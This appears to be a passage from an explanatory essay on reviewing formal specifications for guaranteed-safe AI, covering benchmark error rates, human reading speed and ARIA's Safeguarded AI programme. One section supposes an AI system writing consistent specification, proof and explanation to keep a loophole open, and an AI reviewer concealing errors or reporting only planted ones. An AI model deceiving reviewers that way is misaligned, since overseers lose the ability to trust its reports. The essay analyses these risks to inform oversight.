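*A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could write programs with proofs when given only formal specifications. The share of tasks solved by at least one model was 82 per cent in Dafny (a language designed for automatic proof), 44 per cent in Verus (which verifies programs written in Rust) and 27 per cent in Lean. The researchers inspected five random successes for each combination of language and task source. About 9 per cent of the specifications were too weak, and AI systems had translated another 15 per cent badly from one formal language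 to another. So in roughly a quarter of the inspected successes, the models had proved something other than what the task's author intended.

Specification length was also the weakest of the three predictors of success that Bursuc and colleagues examined. A longer specification may therefore add little to the AI system's work while adding to the reviewer's, at least for tasks like these, which mostly need fewer than 100 lines of code.

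Mathematics should be easier, since mathematicians define their terms exactly, but *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) found errors in about 40 per cent of the formal statements in miniF2F, a widely used collection of problems. *Advocate for Complete Benchmarks for Formal Reasoning* (2025) notes that people were still finding errors in miniF2F four years after its release. The same paper describes an autoformalisation system whose reported accuracy was 97 per cent, but fell to 67 per cent when a Lean expert judged its output.

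Careful work by professionals lowers the error rate, but not to near zero. People formalised and reviewed 50 theorems from a leading journal for *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026). AI audits then found mistakes in 11 of the formal statements. In another 7 cases, the published paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, and the theorem was false without it. The audits alternated between models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and people checked everything the models reported. By October 2026, nobody had found another mistake in the statements.

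These rates aren't comparable, because the collections differ in difficulty and in what counts as an error. But they show that experts often make mistakes even in formal statements a few lines long, and that AI systems are already useful for finding them. They don't show how many errors both people and AI systems missed, though *Beyond Compilation* (2026) gives some idea for 227 textbook statements. A two-stage review, with Claude Opus 5.5 running the first stage, missed about one in six of the errors that people had confirmed. The people's judgments were also imperfect, since Lean showed that a majority of them had accepted at least three unfaithful statements.

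### What people notice

Few user studies measure how many errors people find in a specification. In *SpecSyn* (2026), 17 graduate students rated specifications of 14 functions on a five-point scale, and gave the AI-written ones about the same ratings as the reference ones. But a specification can read well and still be wrong, like the "strong" one that accepted an empty list.

*Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations* (2026) describes a trial in which seven master's students worked on 42 small verification tasks and had an AI tool for half of them. They succeeded in 85.7 per cent of the tasks with the tool. The students could tell when they had finished because each task came with tests that would pass only if the specification was right, but the reviewer of a new world model has no such tests.

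*Modern Software Engineering with Verification Agents* (2026) outlines an experiment closer to what a reviewer does. Readers would answer questions about five specifications, each written in two formal languages. Some questions would have no answer in the text, and one specification would contain a deliberately wrong clause, to catch readers who answer from memory. The paper reports no results yet.

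OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* also provides a practical trial, since it presents mathematical arguments generated by an AI system. OpenAI's staff helped to prepare the manuscripts and formalise the proofs in Lean, and the company took responsibility for their correctness. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, a commentary on the release, OpenAI listed twelve main formal statements and the axioms they use. An outsider who trusts Lean can therefore check twelve statements instead of reading 249 pages.

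This is the saving that guaranteed safe AI aims for, but someone still had to read the twelve statements. The release labelled them "agent-reviewed", and noze notes that peer review hadn't begun. People had given more attention to an earlier result, an AI-generated solution to a geometry problem. OpenAI sent it to independent mathematicians in May 2026, and they checked it and wrote a 19-page companion to it.

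The twelve statements also depend on mathematical definitions that many people already use and understand. A specification for a hospital would need new definitions, which its reviewers would also have to read.

### How much people can read

Most evidence on reading speed comes from ordinary code. Chris Kemerer and Mark Paulk analysed code reviews by programmers in training courses and found in 2009 that 200 lines an hour or less was an effective rate. Formal logic is usually denser than code, so a specification of the same length probably takes longer to review.

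The table estimates how long an expert would take to carefully read seL4's 4,900-line abstract specification once, and how long a text 100 times as long would take. The estimates assume that the expert can concentrate on such reading for four hours a day, 220 days a year. They exclude the time to learn the subject, discuss doubts and correct mistakes.

| Reading speed | 4,900 lines | 490,000 lines |
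|---|---|---|
| 200 lines an hour | 6 days | 2.8 person-years |
| 100 lines an hour | 12 days | 5.6 person-years |
| 20 lines an hour | 61 days | 28 person-years |

Reading the seL4 specification at the slowest speed would take nearly as long as the four person-months spent writing it. Reading even the longer text at the middle speed would take far less labour than the 20 person-years spent on seL4's proof. That would be affordable for a national electricity grid, and keeping up with changes might be too. If 1 per cent of the 490,000 lines changed each week, two or three reviewers could read the changes.

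Dividing the longer text among 100 specialists would cut the reading time to 12 days, but someone would also have to check how the parts affect each other. The 100 parts form 4,950 pairs, and at an hour per pair, checking them all would take about as much labour as all the reading. If each part has a written interface with only four others, 200 pairs remain to be checked. Clear boundaries between the parts therefore matter almost as much as brevity.

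The errors that reviewers miss are a harder problem. Suppose the long text contains one error in every 100 lines, or 4,900 errors. A reviewer who misses one in six, the rate in *Beyond Compilation*, would leave about 820. A second reviewer who misses errors at the same rate, but independently of the first, would reduce this to about 140.

People also review less carefully when there is too much to read. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company that set out to double its output with AI. Proposed code changes rose to 3.1 times their earlier number, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. By the end, people reviewed 68 per cent of changes, down from 89, and left written comments on 21 per cent, down from 39. AI systems reviewed 84 per cent, up from 19.

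The company saw no obvious harm from this. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed about the same or fell slightly, although He and colleagues warn that this measure misses many defects. The same result would be even less reassuring for a specification. Faulty code often fails visibly, and then somebody repairs it, but a pump that follows formula A works exactly as specified, and nobody may notice the mistake until a patient receives two doses within minutes.

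### When one AI system writes everything

The main objection to this help is that one AI system might write the specification, the proof and the explanation. Suppose it takes "in an hour" to mean a clock hour. It then writes formula A, proves that the pump meets it, tells the doctor that the limit is 10 milligrams an hour and chooses test schedules that never run from one clock hour into the next. These all agree with each other, so nothing alerts the doctor to the misreading. An AI system could also produce the same documents on purpose to keep a loophole open. Ammann treats this as an open question and writes that the help people can get from AI still depends on how aligned and reliable it is.

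The objection applies to some methods more than others. If an AI system finds a schedule that satisfies A and breaks B, or proves that two formulas are equivalent, a simple program can check the result even if the system is untrustworthy. But no program can confirm that an explanation is faithful. An AI system that reports no problems may also have missed or hidden one, so reviewers can trust such a report less than a counterexample.

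Even a checked proof of equivalence needs careful interpretation. CLEVER's test counts two specifications as equivalent if exactly the same programs satisfy both. Any two specifications that no program can satisfy therefore pass the test, and Sosso and colleagues found two such cases. They suggest requiring an example program that satisfies each specification.

One response is to use models from different developers. In the CLEVER audit, GPT-5.4 and Kimi also found most of the flaws that Claude found, so Claude is unlikely to have invented them. But of the 81 tasks that the audit marked as flawed (the 80 wrong references and one with a faulty shared definition), GPT-5.4 missed 5 and Kimi missed 19, including four that both missed. If their misses were unrelated, they would share about one (5 × 19 / 81 ≈ 1.2), and an overlap of four or more would occur in only about one in 100 such audits.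 Some flaws are probably hard for every model to find, and models also learn from much of the same text. A second model therefore helps less than the calculation with two unrelated reviewers suggests.

In adversarial review, one AI system looks for flaws in what another has written. A system that searches for proofs can expose flaws without being told to, because it will use any gap that makes its task easier. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) describes how Aristotle, an AI prover, appeared to solve a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The formal statement was weaker than the question Erdős had meant, and nobody had noticed until Aristotle found a trivial proof. Reviewers could use this behavior deliberately by asking for the easiest way to satisfy a draft specification. For the pump, the easiest way is never to give any painkiller, which shows that the specification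 lacks a requirement to relieve pain.

An AI system asked to find errors in a specification might not report them if it has the same aims as the system that wrote it. Reviewers can test it by planting errors, but a capable system may recognise the planted errors and report only those. This check is therefore better at catching accidental errors than deliberate ones.

Small reusable libraries reduce the amount of text people must review. Once experts approve a definition of "in any 60 minutes", thousands of specifications can use it. Lahiri's example is an invariant for a whole program module, which can replace hundreds of specifications for its functions. He also describes 3DGen, which uses AI to translate descriptions of data formats into a small specialised language. Established software then turns the result into provably correct code, and researchers have used 3DGen for 20 standard network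 formats. If libraries covered 90 per cent of the 490,000 lines, a reviewer reading 100 lines an hour could finish the rest in about seven months.

A mistake in a library affects every specification that uses it, so library definitions deserve much slower reading than the rest. But many people will use them, so someone is more likely to notice an error. Libraries work best for ideas that people in many fields already share, such as a period of time or a network format. Hospitals could all use one definition of "in any 60 minutes", but they would have to agree on what counts as harm before they could share a definition of harm.

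## What ARIA's programme set out to specify, and what it chose

ARIA set up Safeguarded AI to show that people can write specifications of real-world safety in at least some domains. It gave the programme £59 million, and how it has spent the money is evidence of where its staff think formal world models are practical.

In the 2024 thesis, Dalrymple named three claims he wanted to challenge. One was that nobody can formally specify what it means for a system to be safe in the real world. He planned to answer it with a tool that experts on power grids, epidemics or research planning could use to write models and specifications without being mathematicians. The other two, both economic, were that training an AI system to meet such a specification would cost too much to be competitive, and that nobody would use the system anyway. By the end of the programme, he wanted a demonstration of an AI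 system beating existing operations on both performance and robustness in at least one narrow domain. Full deployment in that domain had to be worth billions of pounds.

Dalrymple hoped that demonstrating a safe controller for one electricity grid would change what governments and companies thought possible, although the controller itself would not protect anybody from a dangerous general-purpose AI system. He used a simple game-theoretic model in which they decide whether to use the most powerful AI only with quantitative safety guarantees. In the model, cooperation becomes a stable choice if the research takes less than 15 years and the guaranteed systems earn more than 5 per cent of what unrestricted AI would. In a later revision of the thesis, Dalrymple put current perceptions of these figures at 30 years and 3 per cent, and hoped that a successful programme would move them to 13 years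 and 6 per cent.

### Which domains qualified

Dalrymple gave seven criteria for choosing where to try an early demonstration. Most concern usefulness. For example, the domain should have an existing method to compare with, and it should offer problems of increasing size, from nearly trivial to commercially important. Two criteria determine what kind of world model the domain needs:

- "Known in principle" means that scientists broadly agree on how the domain works and can measure it in enough detail.
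- "Predictable in principle" means that small differences in the starting conditions don't swamp the prediction.

The difficulty should instead be that "there's just a lot of moving parts". Suppose an AI controller charges electric cars on a street where one cable serves 40 houses and can carry 200 kilowatts. If each charger draws up to 7 kilowatts and each house uses at most 3 kilowatts for everything else, the controller can charge 11 cars at once (40 × 3 + 11 × 7 = 197). A city with 10,000 such streets needs a longer table of cables and houses but the same rules, so the part that takes the most thought to review hardly grows.

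This model represents the residents only through the 3-kilowatt limit. That limit has to come from records of electricity use, and residents could exceed it on a freezing evening when everybody plugs in a heater. The 14 kilowatts that each house's main fuse allows would be a more cautious limit, but it would make any proof impossible, because the houses alone could then overload the cable.

The two criteria exclude much of the open world. An AI medical adviser fails the first, because doctors disagree about many treatments and can't measure most of what happens inside a patient. An AI system that trades shares probably fails the second, because a small piece of news can cause a large swing in prices. Dalrymple was therefore challenging the claim that real-world safety can't be specified, but only in fields where scientists already knew most of what a specification would need.

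However, his list of possible applications also included epidemiology, climate and weather prediction, and research and development planning. These fit the criteria badly. If errors in a temperature forecast double every two days, an error of 0.1 degrees grows to 12.8 degrees in two weeks, and a sound model would have to allow almost any weather. In an epidemic, the number of people each patient infects depends partly on how the public reacts to the news. If that number is between 1.1 and 1.3, 1,000 new cases grow to between 2,600 and 13,800 after ten rounds of infection. A research plan depends on discoveries that nobody has made yet.

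Dalrymple described the list as areas ARIA was exploring, and each area includes easier questions. A 30-year rainfall average, for instance, depends much less on today's weather than a forecast for a particular day does. But judging by the list, ARIA hoped in 2024 to go well beyond cables and chargers.

ARIA also deliberately excluded the easiest domain, verified software, from its August 2024 call for applications. The call described such software as highly suitable for a simplified version of the gatekeeper workflow, because the specification already contains whatever world model it needs. But AI researchers already considered verified software possible and valuable, and ARIA's mission is to change what people think is possible. ARIA therefore limited the call to cyber-physical systems, in which software controls or responds to something physical, and planned to fund verified software separately.

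### What the application teams modelled

ARIA offered £5.4 million to about ten teams for a first phase and planned to spend a little over £8 million on two to four teams in a second. Its most ambitious goal was for an operator to be using one of the resulting systems by 2028. According to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025), nine teams worked on applications.

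In the first phase, ARIA asked the teams to find out what users needed, collect data, and write models and specifications by hand for a series of test problems, from simple to complex. The AI tools for writing longer models and proving things about them were to come in the second phase. A lack of finished proofs from the first phase is therefore weak evidence that such proofs can't be found.

The University of Oxford's *SAGEflex* describes a project that ran from February 2025 to May 2026 and worked on a harder version of the street with the electric cars. It concerned the millions of cars, heat pumps and batteries that Britain expects to connect to its grid over the next decade. Together they could adjust their demand by as much as several large power stations produce. One central computer can't direct them all because that would take too much calculation and communication. The Power Systems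 Architecture Lab's *ARIA SAGEflex* proposes multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which many AI controllers learn to coordinate by trial and error. Grid operators have not adopted this method because it lacks safety guarantees.

The grid meets the criteria well, since engineers understand cables and can measure currents. But a proof would have to cover many controllers that react to one another. If electricity becomes cheap at midnight and every controller starts charging a car, the street's 40 chargers alone draw 280 kilowatts. The model therefore has to describe how the controllers interact as well as how each device works. The project's published descriptions state its aims but don't report a model size, a finished proof or a deployment.

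ARIA has given more detail about a project on pharmaceutical supply chains by HASH, a software start-up. ARIA reports that the team interviewed more than 80 people who work in these supply chains, built a library of mathematical models of the processes, and identified promising uses for AI. The interviews suggest that even in a narrow domain, much of the work is learning from people about things that physics doesn't determine, such as who may release a batch of medicine or what happens when a shipment arrives late.

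HASH also makes Petrinaut, an editor and simulator for Petri nets, which are a common way to model such processes. A Petri net has places that hold tokens, and transitions that move them. Suppose a refrigerated lorry has room for 20 boxes of vaccine. A "load" transition removes one token from "free spaces" and one from "boxes in store", and adds one to "boxes on board". An "unload" transition removes a token from "boxes on board" and adds one to "free spaces" and one to "boxes delivered". Neither transition changes the sum of free spaces and boxes on board:

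free spaces + boxes on board = 20

Since the number of free spaces can't be negative, the lorry never carries more than 20 boxes. The equation is a certificate that a program can check against each transition separately, however many journeys the lorry makes. A pharmacist could review this net, but it doesn't cover the refrigerator breaking down. To cover that, somebody would have to add a transition that turns good boxes into spoiled ones and specify when it can happen.

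In May 2026, HASH was still some way from proving anything about a real supply chain. Its chief executive, Dei Vilkinsons, wrote that month that the company was working with chemical and pharmaceutical firms on systems ready for the programme's methods, and hoped to extend its models to support probabilistic proofs of safety. He did not say how large the models were. ARIA's call also named clinical trials and telecommunications, but ARIA's summary of the programme reports no models or results for either.

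### The change of course

ARIA had planned to give £18 million to a single non-profit that would train AI systems to write world models, search for proofs and produce controllers that are easy to verify. Dalrymple had already relaxed the standard for those proofs. He first required sound bounds, which are never too optimistic if the model is right. In his revision, he also accepted estimates that are guaranteed to become accurate only as computing time grows without limit.

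ARIA stopped the selection shortly before applications closed. Its interview with Dalrymple, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), gives his reasons. The last four or five leading AI models had exceeded his expectations, and he now expected general-purpose models to acquire most of the skills he had wanted to pay for. He had told colleagues that he would probably reject every applicant. ARIA's chief technology officer asked why they shouldn't stop at once, and the chief executive agreed that they should.

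In 2026 ARIA also cancelled the second phase of applications, but it let the first-phase teams finish and was considering extensions for a few of them. ARIA explained that the programme was meant to demonstrate a safer way to deploy powerful AI than a general-purpose chat service. That aim had depended partly on the possibility that AI with dangerous uses would not become openly available, and ARIA now considered this ruled out.

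Ammann then took over from Dalrymple, who became the programme's technical adviser. In the May 2026 thesis, she moved the £18 million to tools for modelling and proof. She thought countries were less likely to agree in time that powerful AI should be deployed only through gatekeepers, and adopted the more modest aim of making society harder to harm, starting with cybersecurity. She still plans to cover power grids, transport and medical devices later, as the tools improve.

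#### Consistency instead of correctness

Epidemiology and climate are also still on the list, now with ecology and macroeconomics, but the goal has changed. Ammann wants scientific models that people can combine and audit more easily, and doesn't propose to certify AI systems that act on their own in these domains. She notes that where evidence is mixed and causes are uncertain, people may have to verify consistency instead of correctness.

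Suppose an epidemic model predicts 10,000 infections in a region and assumes that 2 per cent of infected people go to hospital, which implies 200 admissions. If a hospital model for the same region predicts 500 admissions from those infections, a checker can detect the contradiction, but it can't determine which model is wrong. It also can't detect the error if both models use the same wrong percentage.

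Checking consistency would still be useful, because large scientific models combine the work of many groups and contradictions between the parts are hard to find by reading. But showing that a model is consistent isn't enough to support a claim that harm will stay below 1 in 10,000. In 2024, the phrase "known in principle" was also meant to exclude domains where causes are uncertain. Ammann's proposal brings those domains back into the programme by requiring only a weaker result.

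### Tools for writing and reviewing models

The tools start with a shared language. ARIA funded 22 theory projects to define languages for world models, specifications, neural networks and certificates. These include projects led by Capucci and by Myers, whose rule for combining certificates is an early result. ARIA wanted the projects to produce a single definition about as long as a dissertation. Everyone who relies on a model written in these languages would depend on that definition, but specialists could review it once for all models, as with a shared software library. ARIA reports that seven of the projects had closed by August 2026. In May, Ammann described the definition as still to be delivered.

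Another group is building a database for models and proofs. Innovate UK Business Connect's funding call notice, *ARIA*, lists a budget of £14.2 million for the database and the interfaces together, with a decision after 12 months on whether each project should continue.

Ammann wants this database to check proofs whenever somebody changes a model. Suppose one engineer adds a house to the street with 40 houses. The total rises from 197 to 200 kilowatts, which the cable can just carry. A colleague raises the chargers' power from 7 to 7.2 kilowatts, which on its own gives a total of 199.2. Ordinary version control would accept both edits because they change different lines, but together they give 202.2 kilowatts. The planned database would reject the combination and report which limit it breaks. People who review one change at a time could easily miss the overload.

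HASH leads the work on the interfaces people use to write and audit models with help from AI. Besides Petrinaut, Vilkinsons mentions Brunch and hgres. HASH uses Brunch to study how people and AI agents can work on specifications together. The hgres database records where each piece of information came from and how it has changed. A reviewer who doubts the 3-kilowatt limit could use such a record to find the measurements behind it.

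Ammann also refers readers to CatColab, the Topos Institute's shared workspace for building formal conceptual models. A conceptual model can be as simple as a diagram of which quantities raise or lower others. In an epidemic, for example, more infections make people more careful, which reduces infections. Software can find every feedback loop like this in a diagram with hundreds of arrows. An epidemiologist can check the arrows without reading equations, but the arrows don't show how strong each effect is, which a proof about hospital beds would need.

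These tools address difficulties in reviewing long models. But no published trial has had reviewers use them on a world model with known errors, so nobody yet knows how much more text a person can check with them.

### A retreat, or a response to faster AI?

A sceptic could see ARIA's change of course as a retreat to domains where specifications are short. In 2024 ARIA set verified software aside on the grounds that it would not change anybody's mind. By late 2026 it had committed £22 million to eight cybersecurity projects, about four times what it had offered the first-phase teams working on physical systems.

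ARIA's case for cybersecurity supports this reading. In its May 2026 call, ARIA limits the problem to what an attacker can do by "sending bits through wires", and argues that the possible attacks are therefore bounded and can in principle be fully described. This is close to the definition of a narrow domain. The limit excludes attacks that deceive employees, exploit a badly configured system, tamper with a supplier's product or measure a chip's physical behaviour. ARIA cites estimates that attacks which don't rely on deception or compromised suppliers cause only 30 to 40 per cent of the cost of cybercrime. By those estimates, the proofs would not cover the attacks that cause most of the cost.

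Good evidence also supports ARIA's explanation that AI had improved faster than the agency expected. The cancelled £18 million would have paid for skills that general-purpose models were already acquiring. Sosso and colleagues found that Claude wrote acceptable specifications for nearly every task in a benchmark, which suggests that Dalrymple was right about this. ARIA has not reported that the attempts to model grids or supply chains failed. It cancelled the second phase before all of the first-phase teams had finished, so the decision can't have rested on their complete results.

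Faster AI explains the end of the machine-learning work better than it explains the choice of cybersecurity, because a system that finds proofs quickly would help a grid operator too. Dalrymple gave a separate reason for that choice. He wanted results sooner because there was less time before AI changes society, and feedback comes faster in information technology. He suggested a verified firewall for the internet connections that power grids, water systems and air traffic control now use in place of dedicated wires. Engineers can test a firewall by attacking it the day they finish it, while a grid controller may need a winter of measurements to show whether its model holds. But feedback on a firewall is fast largely because it requires modelling so little of the outside world. ARIA's reason therefore overlaps with the sceptic's, since the domains that can produce results in limited time are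 the ones with short specifications.

Even these specifications are laborious to write. ARIA notes that manufacturers usually describe a processor's instructions only in ordinary language, in documents hundreds of pages long, and that the ambiguities show up when two chips behave differently. It also warns that a specification may be incomplete and that its assumptions may fail in use. The projects therefore run in eight-week cycles. A team builds and verifies a component for six weeks, an independent red team attacks it for a week, and the builders spend the last week studying the results and picking their next target. If red teams report breaking into components with valid proofs, those reports would be direct evidence about how often specifications and their assumptions are wrong.

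That evidence is not available yet. ARIA planned for the first teams to start in September 2026. Their targets include software that contains AI agents and code that runs on millions of Android devices. In December ARIA was still accepting proposals for further teams and had not announced a completed proof. Ammann has left open whether there will be another call for applications in 2027. ARIA still names balancing electricity grids as a possible demonstration, but the programme ends in December 2027. The demonstration would have to come from an extended first-phase project or a team ARIA has yet to choose.
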